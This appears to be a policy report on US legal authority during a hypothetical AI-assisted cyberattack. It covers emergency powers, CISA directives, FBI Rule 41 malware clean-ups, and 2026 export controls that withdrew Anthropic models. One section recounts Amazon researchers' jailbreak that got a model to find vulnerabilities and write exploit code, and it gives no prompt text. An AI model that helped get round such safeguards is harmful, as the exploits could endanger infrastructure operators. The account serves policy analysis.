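For a significant incident, the White House can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which agencies share what they know and divide up the work. The group cannot overrule its members. One met after Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds, a breach that came to light in December 2020. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) describes how the White House took until mid-February to put one official in charge. The group closed in April, and a month later most federal agencies had still not filed the legally required reports on the breach.

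Ihme and colleagues also looked at the attacks on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, in 2024. Officials did not rate either attack as significant, so neither led to a coordination group. Colonial's shutdown caused panic buying of petrol along the East Coast, so the threshold for significance leaves a lot to officials' judgement.

Andrew Faulhaber, in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, also points out that CISA is supposed to coordinate the national response but has no clear authority to direct other departments. He proposes a permanent operations centre where the agencies would work in the same place, since an attack might cut the communications they use to coordinate. The centre would solve that problem without a new law, but the White House would still have to settle disagreements between departments.

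The president could declare a national emergency on Saturday afternoon. The declaration would make available only specific powers that Congress has already written into other laws, and the president must say which ones. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A president who sent federal technicians into a hospital's network against its wishes would face the same objection.

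### A declaration that opens a fund

A 2021 law in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident if one has happened or is about to happen and the resources otherwise available are probably insufficient to deal with it. The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, and cannot delegate the decision.

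A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary must notify Congress immediately, publish the declaration within 72 hours without naming any private victim, and report on the spending within 180 days.

CISA then coordinates technical help from federal agencies, and the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund becomes available. Under the U.S. Code, the fund can help governments and private companies by paying for technicians, replacement equipment and grants. The Secretary can also sign standby contracts with response firms, the nearest American equivalent to the European reserve. None of these powers allows an official to give a victim orders.

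Congress set aside $100 million for the fund, at $20 million a year for five years. Nevada's outside help cost $1.3 million, so the full amount would pay for about 75 recoveries of that size, but the invented attack has more than 270 victims. No Secretary appears to have ever made a declaration, so nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive.

### Orders to power companies and pipelines

The government's strongest power over private companies in a cyberattack applies to the electric grid. Under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency when a cyberattack seriously disrupts the systems that keep the grid reliable, or is about to. The Secretary of Energy can then order grid operators and power companies to take any emergency measures the Secretary considers necessary, without first holding a hearing. For example, the Secretary could order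 a company to cut power to one district to prevent a regional blackout, or to disconnect its control systems from outside networks.

Each order expires after 15 days unless the president finds that the emergency is continuing, and the president must notify Congress. No president used this power in its first ten years.

In the hypothetical case, an order could cover the two large power companies. It probably could not cover the small city's utility, because the law applies to the high-voltage grid and supplies to vital defence sites, while local lines are mostly left to the states. The Secretary of Energy also has an older power to order plants to keep running during a shortage, which would help maintain the electricity supply but would do nothing about the intruders. The Department of Energy used this power in 2025 to stop coal plants closing, and opponents challenged those orders in court.

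The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security. When a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company shut its pipeline, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted after five days. No official ordered the shutdown or the restart. TSA responded with security directives, which it can issue without public consultation when it must act immediately to protect transportation. Each directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

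The directives require operators of the most critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours (originally 12) and to have someone available to the government at any hour. A second directive required specific defences. Operators complained that these did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to let them choose how to achieve the required results.

On the Saturday in this hypothetical scenario, TSA could tell other pipeline companies to check for the same intruders and cut risky connections. It would have little reason to order the company to reopen the closed pipeline, because the company's engineers would know better than TSA whether they could trust the controls.

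### Banks, hospitals, water utilities and states

Banks already have federal examiners who know their systems. If a bank's unsafe practices threaten its finances, its regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in court. A law from the 1933 banking crisis also lets the president restrict the business of most large banks during an emergency. The regulators' ordinary powers would be more useful, because closing banks would stop everyone from moving money, not just the attackers.

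Hospitals have no equivalent. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency for 90 days at a time and relax some of the rules attached to government health insurance. After the attack on Change Healthcare, the department paid some hospitals in advance because they could not send bills. Privacy regulators can fine a hospital for poor security, but usually years later. No federal official has clear power to make a hospital accept technicians, or to order a hospital or the company that hosts its records to disconnect its network.

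Water is a partial exception. In Minnesota, local operators decided whether to take equipment offline, FOX 9 reported. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, can issue emergency orders if a deliberate attempt to disrupt the supply may seriously endanger people's health. It can do this only if state and local authorities have not acted to protect people. In the invented case they are acting, though with too few staff, so an EPA order could be challenged.

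EPA has had trouble imposing even routine requirements. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from two associations of water utilities, and EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

Federal officials have the least authority over the five state governments. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, and no law lets CISA direct a state's computer staff. A governor can ask the president to declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. Federal money can then pay for generators, supplies and extra staff. Spending on one emergency can exceed $5 million only if the president finds that more is needed and reports to Congress.

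### CISA's orders to federal agencies

The attackers would probably try the same passwords and vulnerabilities on the federal government. CISA can issue two kinds of order to civilian agencies, though neither covers the military's or intelligence agencies' own systems. An emergency directive responds to a threat, vulnerability or incident that puts agencies at substantial risk, and can require any lawful action on their systems. CISA used one in December 2020 to make agencies disconnect the compromised SolarWinds software. A binding operational directive sets longer-term rules, and the Department of Homeland Security must consult the White House budget office on it, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

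The latest important binding directive, BOD 26-04, came out on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) said that AI might further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies must consider four things about a flaw: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them total control. If all four apply, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already used it to get in.

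Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. A three-day deadline would have been quick a few years ago, but it is slow against AI agents that can take over a network within hours.

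CISA's directives are legally binding, but CISA cannot enforce them. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports on an audit by the inspector general of CISA's parent department. A December 2024 directive gave agencies six months to adopt security settings for their cloud services. Of 102 agencies, 88 missed the deadline, and 78 had still not complied by February 2026. Some had not blocked outdated ways of logging in or required a second proof of identity. These basic measures would stop many of the stolen passwords in the invented attack from working.

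### Acting against the attacker

The United States can freeze the property of foreign hackers and the people who fund them. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and every administration since has kept it in force, according to SC Media's *Cyberattacks to remain a national emergency event in the US*. The president has to renew it each year. The power covers only foreign threats, and officials need to know whose assets to freeze.

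On the hypothetical Saturday, officials do not know who attacked. The July water attacks show how long this uncertainty can last. Security researchers suspected an Iranian group within days, but more than three weeks later federal officials had still not formally blamed Iran, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). President Trump had said he did not believe Iran was involved.

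The same problem limits the military. A 2018 law allows US Cyber Command to disrupt attackers' computers abroad, but only if the president or the Secretary of Defense decides that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is responsible for an active and continuing campaign of cyberattacks. The law does not cover criminal gangs, although the military has other authority to operate abroad. Defence officials must tell Congress about such operations.

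Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can also close or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can take control of wired networks only in a war or under a threat of war. The government must compensate the owners. Lawyers disagree about how these powers apply to the internet. Using them could make matters worse, because the technicians restoring hospitals and power stations need the networks that the attackers are using.

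The government has two other tools that act on the attack itself, the FBI's court-approved clean-up of private computers and export controls on AI models. Later sections examine both. Neither would help much on Saturday if the agents ran on open-weight models and moved to new machines faster than investigators could write warrant applications.

### Sending responders where they are needed most

By Saturday evening, the victims are competing for the same few hundred specialists. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept certain orders and fill them before others. The orders must serve national defence, which the law defines to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The president could therefore require a response firm to help the pipeline company before a retailer that called first.

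The government pays for the work, and the act protects the company from liability to customers whose work is delayed as a result. The act does not apply to employment contracts, so officials could direct the firm but not its individual technicians. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The act also does not increase the number of responders, so federal officials would have to decide which hospitals wait for help, probably with poor information.

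The National Guard can add people to the response. Its members can serve under the governor with state funding, under the governor with federal funding, or under the president. Troops under the president's command generally cannot enforce the law. In all three cases, Guard members can work on a private hospital's network only if the hospital agrees. Governors can lend Guard members to one another under an agreement between the states, but few would want to during a nationwide attack.

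Ihme and colleagues note that the White House did not call on the Guard after SolarWinds, even though units from the north-eastern states were then practising for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They suggest that officials did not know what the Guard could do or how to ask for it. They were writing in a US Army War College journal, so they probably favour a larger military role, but this failure would take little to fix.

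### What Washington would know by Sunday

All these decisions depend on knowing who has been hit. Pipeline operators must tell CISA within 24 hours, and banks must tell their regulators within 36 hours. But the US has no general duty to report, so many hospitals and software companies could wait until Monday to tell CISA.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to change this. The law will require organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA missed the legal deadline in October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. It sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations.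 The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, and it will exempt many small businesses, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Even a finished rule would not help much during the weekend of the hypothetical attack, because a hospital that discovered the attack at 2 a.m. on Saturday would have until 2 a.m. on Tuesday to report it. The reports would be more useful for warning organisations about the next wave and working out how the attackers got in.

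### Where the gaps are

| Gap | What the law provides | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Relaxed rules and early payments, but no emergency orders | Each of the 60 decides whether to disconnect or accept help |
| Shared software suppliers | No general emergency orders | The company hosting patient records decides whether to stay online |
| Water utilities | EPA orders if state and local authorities have not acted | Most of the 200 decide for themselves |
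| Local power lines | Mainly state regulation | The small city's utility is probably outside a grid emergency order |
| State governments | Federal help on request | Five governors each run their own recovery |
| Federal agencies | CISA directives without enforcement | Some agencies lack basic protections that CISA has already ordered |
| Command of the response | A coordination group that cannot overrule its members | The White House has to settle disputes between departments |
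| Incident reporting | Rules for some industries; the general rule is unfinished | CISA may not hear from many victims until after the weekend |

Many people who work with small utilities would prefer funding to new federal powers. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, describes a water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the controllers. That person already knows the network needs securing, so an order to do it would add nothing. Watters wants direct funding, shared tools for detecting intruders, and regional help. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) call for hands-on help for smaller systems and stronger defences at large ones, with federal support for both.

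Some of this help has begun. In August the White House announced a six-month pilot in Texas that gives water utilities free services from companies such as Microsoft and Google. The Water Watch Center, a volunteer-backed programme for small utilities, opened the same month, and more than 100 water systems had contacted it by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). The country has about 50,000 community water systems. *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities* (Farmington Voice) reports that two senators have proposed another $300 million a year for water security.

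The people making this argument often stand to gain from it, since security companies would sell the tools and utilities would receive the money. The American Water Works Association (2026), which represents water utilities and helped fight EPA's 2023 instruction, asked Congress for funding after the July attacks. But it also supported a bill under which an independent body would write minimum security requirements, supervised by EPA. Its case is more credible because its own members would have to meet those requirements.

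But money would not fix everything. Many utilities had not changed default passwords or taken controllers off the internet, though both cost little. Most federal agencies missed CISA's deadline for changing their security settings, despite having far larger budgets than a town's water company. Small utilities need people and money, but larger organisations may also need a rule that somebody enforces.

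The gap in federal power over shared suppliers is the hardest to close with money. Suppose the company hosting patient records believes it has removed the attackers and wants to keep its service running because hundreds of other hospitals rely on it. If it is wrong, the attack could reach all of them by Monday. The company already has enough money and technicians, but no federal official has clear power to make it disconnect.

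## The FBI's clean-up of privately owned computers, 2021 to 2026

The FBI cannot make the records company disconnect either, but it can sometimes delete an attacker's software from a private computer without asking the owner. It does this with a search warrant, which police have traditionally used to collect evidence. Since 2021 the FBI has used such warrants to clean hundreds or thousands of victims' computers at a time, and many of the owners did not know that anything was wrong.

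### How a search warrant became a clean-up tool

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Magistrate judges approve most of these warrants. With limited exceptions, they could once authorise searches only within their own court district, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) explains. The country has 94 districts, and one network of hijacked computers can include machines in all of them, so cleaning it up might have taken 94 warrants.

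The Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment in April 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016), and Congress let it take effect that December. One judge can now approve remote searches outside the judge's own district if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if agents are investigating damage to computers in five or more districts. The clean-ups rely on the five-district provision.

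To approve a warrant, the judge must find probable cause that someone has broken the federal law against damaging computers, and that the computers to be searched contain evidence of the crime or things used to commit it. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It defines damage as any impairment to data or a system, so the presence of malware (software written to do harm) is enough. These conditions are easy to meet once an infection has spread across the country.

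The rule lets agents seize or copy information but does not mention repairs. The FBI argues that malware is a tool of the crime and that deleting it is a way of seizing it. In the Volt Typhoon case described below, the FBI argued that hijacked routers were also tools of the crime, although their owners were innocent. It relied on a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allowed police to search the offices of a student newspaper they did not suspect of wrongdoing.

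Agents do not need the owner's consent, but they must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. An email can be enough. A judge can let them delay this if telling owners immediately might seriously jeopardise the investigation. They can normally wait up to 30 days after the search, or longer if the facts justify it.

### Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers had used zero-days to break into Exchange servers, which run many organisations' email. Microsoft called the group Hafnium and believed it was working for the Chinese state. The attackers left behind web shells, small programs that let them return and control the servers. Other groups soon copied them. Press reports suggested that attackers had compromised at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide.

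Microsoft's patch closed the original way in but did not remove web shells that were already there. Owners removed thousands of them during March, with help from free tools and public warnings, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. In the warrant application attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI told a judge in Texas that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to act, because the web shells had unique names that made them hard to find or because the victims lacked the skill to remove them.

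The FBI asked for 14 days from 9 April to remove the web shells. Its agents would use the attackers' web shells to reach each server, copy the web shell as evidence, and then instruct the server to delete it. They had tested the deletion command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on it.

On 13 April the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed hundreds of web shells, all belonging to one early hacking group. The FBI (2021) warned companies the same day that it had not patched any servers or looked for other malware. Hackers could therefore break into an unpatched server again through the same vulnerability. The FBI had asked permission to delay notifying owners until 9 May, but it started emailing them, or their internet providers, when the operation was announced.

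### The Volt Typhoon routers, 2023 to 2024

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for what it says is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. The group targeted American critical infrastructure and hid by sending its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, so that the traffic seemed to come from nearby. Most of these routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer patched.

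The United States and four allies published a warning about the group on 24 May 2023. The FBI acted that December and announced the operation on 31 January 2024, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The FBI found infected routers by sending the botnet's own commands, which other routers would not respond to. It then deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and changed their settings to block contact with the attackers' machines.

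Restarting a router undid the new settings and left it open to reinfection. The FBI also did not remove any other malware. It could not patch routers for which no patch existed, so the Justice Department urged owners to replace them.

The FBI had asked the judge to let it delay telling owners for up to 60 days, according to Justice Department court papers. With notice delayed, an owner who restarted the router in early January, as people do when their internet is slow, would have switched off the FBI's protection without knowing it existed.

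### PlugX, 2024 to 2025

PlugX is a program that lets hackers control a Windows computer and steal its files. A group called Mustang Panda, which the FBI says the Chinese government paid, used a version that spread through USB drives. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled this version, and by July 2024 French police had taken it over, Courthouse News reports. Infected computers contacted the server for instructions, which could include a command for PlugX to delete itself.

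The FBI got its first warrant on 28 August 2024. It needed nine, because each lasted 14 days and the FBI could clean a computer only when that computer contacted the server. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

At least 45,000 internet addresses in the United States had contacted the server since September 2023. One laptop can use many addresses over a year, so this count does not show that the FBI missed nine computers out of ten. But nobody knows how many infected computers stayed offline during those four months. The command cleaned only the computer, so an infected USB drive could reinfect it.

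The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, on the grounds that publicity could prompt the hackers to change the malware. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in late August probably waited more than four months to hear about it, and would have heard only if the internet provider passed the message on.

### The operations of 2026

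In April 2026 the FBI cleaned up TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. The hackers had changed the routers' settings to send some users to fake versions of websites such as Microsoft's email service, where the hackers collected passwords. The FBI restored the correct settings and blocked the hackers' original way in, according to the Justice Department. This operation came closer than the FBI's other clean-ups to fixing the underlying flaw. Owners could still reverse the changes, and the department asked them to update or replace their routers.

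The most recent clean-up targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. They then sold ransomware gangs access to the infected computers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and ransomware attacks that used it had cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million. On 12 November 2026, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the malware's removal from more than 100 servers.

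Police in nine countries took part in a wider operation that cleaned 681 websites, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *FBI Says SEO Poisoning Led To $28 Million In Ransomware Payments* reports that the FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected sites by October. If both counts cover the same sites, more than 300 were still infected.

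Agents can also cut attackers off without touching any victim's computer. In March 2026 they seized domains and servers that controlled four botnets with over three million infected devices, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*. In August they disabled two Chinese hacking tools by seizing web domains that the tools needed to run, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026). Such seizures intrude less on owners and can affect far more devices, but they leave the malware in place.

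Attackers can also rebuild after a clean-up. In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by the Chinese company behind a group called Flax Typhoon. Two years later the FBI seized two more of the company's hacking tools, according to the Associated Press' *The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations* (2026).

No operation of either kind against ARTEX had become public by early December 2026. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI instead published 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks and signs that defenders can look for. Rule 41 is probably poorly suited to ARTEX. The tool runs on its operator's machines and often gets in with stolen passwords, so there may be no common program to delete from the victims' computers. Agents could seize an ARTEX server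 in the United States, but the operator could rent another.

### Weeks and months against three hours

| Operation | Starting point | Action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers | Microsoft's announcement, 2 March 2021 | 13 April 2021 | Six weeks |
| Volt Typhoon routers | Public warning, 24 May 2023 | December 2023 | More than six months |
| PlugX | Sekoia finds the control server, September 2023 | First warrant, 28 August 2024 | About 11 months |
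| TP-Link routers | Hijacking under way by 2024 | Announced 7 April 2026 | More than a year |
| Gootloader | Malware in use by 2018 | Announced 12 November 2026 | About eight years |

For the 2026 operations, the time runs from the first known attacks, because the Justice Department has not said when investigators discovered them.

The Exchange operation was the fastest in the table, but it still took more than 300 times as long as the ARTEX intrusions that reached administrator access in under three hours. A warrant cannot stop an intrusion that fast while it is happening.

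The comparison is a little unfair, because the FBI designed these operations to remove hackers who had established lasting access. In Nevada, a clean-up six weeks after the break-in would have come well before the attackers encrypted anything, if anyone had known they were there. The same clean-up would be too late against attackers who finish in an afternoon.

The technical preparation probably takes longer than getting a judge's approval. In the PlugX case, the FBI agent swore the ninth application by telephone, but agents first had to understand the malware, find the infected computers and test a command to remove it safely. AI might shorten some of this work. In a strategy published in September 2026, the FBI said it would use AI agents to expand its disruption of attackers, according to CyberScoop. The FBI would still need to test each command on the kinds of machine that would receive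 it.

### Consent, late notice and damage

The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2016 amendment. In its comments, it quoted a narrower version by Orin Kerr, a law professor who sat on the subcommittee that considered the change. Kerr's version would have allowed these warrants only when investigators could not reasonably locate a computer. The FBI knew of at least eight districts with infected Exchange servers, so it would have needed a warrant in each. That would have been manageable for Exchange but much harder for PlugX, where infected computers appeared one at a time all over the country.

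Defenders of the amendment reply that it changed which judge can issue a warrant and left the other protections in place. An article in The Cipher Brief points out that agents still need probable cause, a description of what they will search and seize, and the approval of a neutral judge. But the judge hears only from the government before issuing the warrant, and owners have little reason to sue afterwards over the loss of a program they never wanted. Courts have therefore had few chances to test the theory that deleting malware counts as seizing it.

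A better reason to worry is that the main limits on these operations come from the individual warrants. In the Exchange, router and PlugX operations, the FBI asked to remove specific malware and collect a little technical information, and the warrants did not let it read anybody's files. Rule 41 does not confine agents to clean-ups, so a future application could ask for more, and the judge would have to notice that it did.

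The FBI often cannot ask every owner first, because it may know only an internet address. The Exchange operation suggests a reasonable compromise. The government spent weeks urging owners to act, and the FBI accessed computers only after hundreds of owners had not. Rule 41 does not require that effort, but it could, at least where the attackers already know that investigators have discovered them.

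The FBI has a fairly strong reason to keep an operation secret until it ends. The hackers behind the Flax Typhoon botnet tried to stop the FBI while it was dismantling their network, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. They failed, but might have succeeded with advance warning. Secrecy protects much less once the operation is over, and a message sent through an internet provider can easily go unread. An owner who never hears from the FBI does not learn of the break-in and may keep using stolen passwords.

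The FBI could also break the computers it is trying to clean. The Justice Department says that agents tested their commands before the Exchange, router and PlugX operations, and that the commands did not affect normal functions. Nobody appears to have published an independent check. Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it, since even CrowdStrike, an experienced security company, sent out a faulty update in 2024. A mistake that would be a nuisance on a home router could hurt people if it happened on a hospital's server or a water utility's controller.

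### What a warrant cannot do

These operations rarely fix the vulnerability that let the attackers in. Installing a patch changes the owner's software, so it is harder to describe as seizing a criminal's tool. Even if judges allowed it, the FBI would face the same risks and staff shortages that make owners slow to patch.

The clean-ups are also limited to computers in the United States, so foreign partners have to clean machines in their own countries. The FBI sent the PlugX command only to US computers and relied on French police to deal with the control server. Japan has passed a law that lets its officials neutralise servers abroad, and a later section describes this law.

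Within the United States, the FBI can act only after an attack has begun. It needs a judge's approval before it acts. Courts accept some emergency searches without a warrant, but the FBI obtained warrants for all the clean-ups described here. The five-district provision applies only to computers that someone has already damaged. If the FBI had learned on the Friday afternoon of the invented attack which 200 water utilities the hackers would hit that evening, it could have warned them by phone, but it could not have used this provision on their computers until the hackers had got in.

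## How the US government restricted AI models in 2026

A search warrant lets the FBI act only after attackers have broken in, but restricting an AI model can prevent them from using it in the first place. The US government tried to restrict models several times in 2026, once with a legal order and otherwise by asking AI companies.

### The 2 June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The final version shortened the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

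McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can hack, and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models.

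The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have done so, because it cited no existing law that allows a permit system and Congress had not passed a new one.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Any limit on sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on American companies for many of the models it tests.

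### The 12 June order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter immediately barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

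The government had learned of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials.

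David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a broader reason that an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. That reasoning would justify holding back any model that can hack this well, even if nobody had bypassed its safeguards.

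Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. The company also reported that every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It called the behaviour routine defensive work that Fable 5 normally blocks only as an extra precaution.

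Anthropic's test is the most specific evidence either side has published, though the company had a lot of money at stake. If the test is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had found one way around the safeguards would find another that gave access to the full abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The dispute is therefore about how likely a narrow bypass is to lead to a wide one, and neither side has published evidence on that.

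Officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report relied on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

### How an export control can stop a model

Export controls limit which goods and technology, such as weapons or advanced chips, people may send out of a country. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

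The Commerce Department usually consults the public before it changes these rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular item. It has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

The June letter cut off all users only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. A company that checked every customer's passport could have kept serving Americans, and the model would then have remained available to an American criminal or a foreign spy with a stolen American account. Transformer argues that the government knew Anthropic would have to withdraw the models completely, and wanted that result.

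An export control works only if a company can still switch the model off, so it does nothing about open-weight copies already in circulation. US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s similarly failed because encryption software had become freely available around the world, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

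### What the government had to show, and to whom

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground requires proof that anyone has misused the item.

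The regulation is a poor fit for the letter. It covers a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The department also did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses it feared, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

More fundamentally, using a model may not be an export at all. A user in Paris receives answers from the model, but its files stay on computers that Anthropic controls. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

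The department could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules do not treat a program as disclosed just because an expert could slowly work out its source code. Rozenshtein finds the department's authority plausible on a different theory, under which some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build hacking tools. But the letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, so the government would probably have struggled to defend it on that theory.

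Very few people had to approve the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. No judge had to approve it either, whereas the FBI needs a warrant to delete malware from even one router.

A company can sue afterwards, but the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

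### What defenders lost

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It also allowed access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and they had gone two weeks without the model. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing partners in other countries.

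The immediate damage was probably modest, because defenders had used the new models for only three days and could presumably go back to the older Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name. A shutdown would do much more harm once hospitals and utilities had built a model into their daily security work.

Some of the drawbacks remained after the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

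Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials and companies had no shared measure like this in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. Because Anthropic proposed the test after the dispute, the government should have others check the criteria before adopting it.

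### OpenAI's limited release

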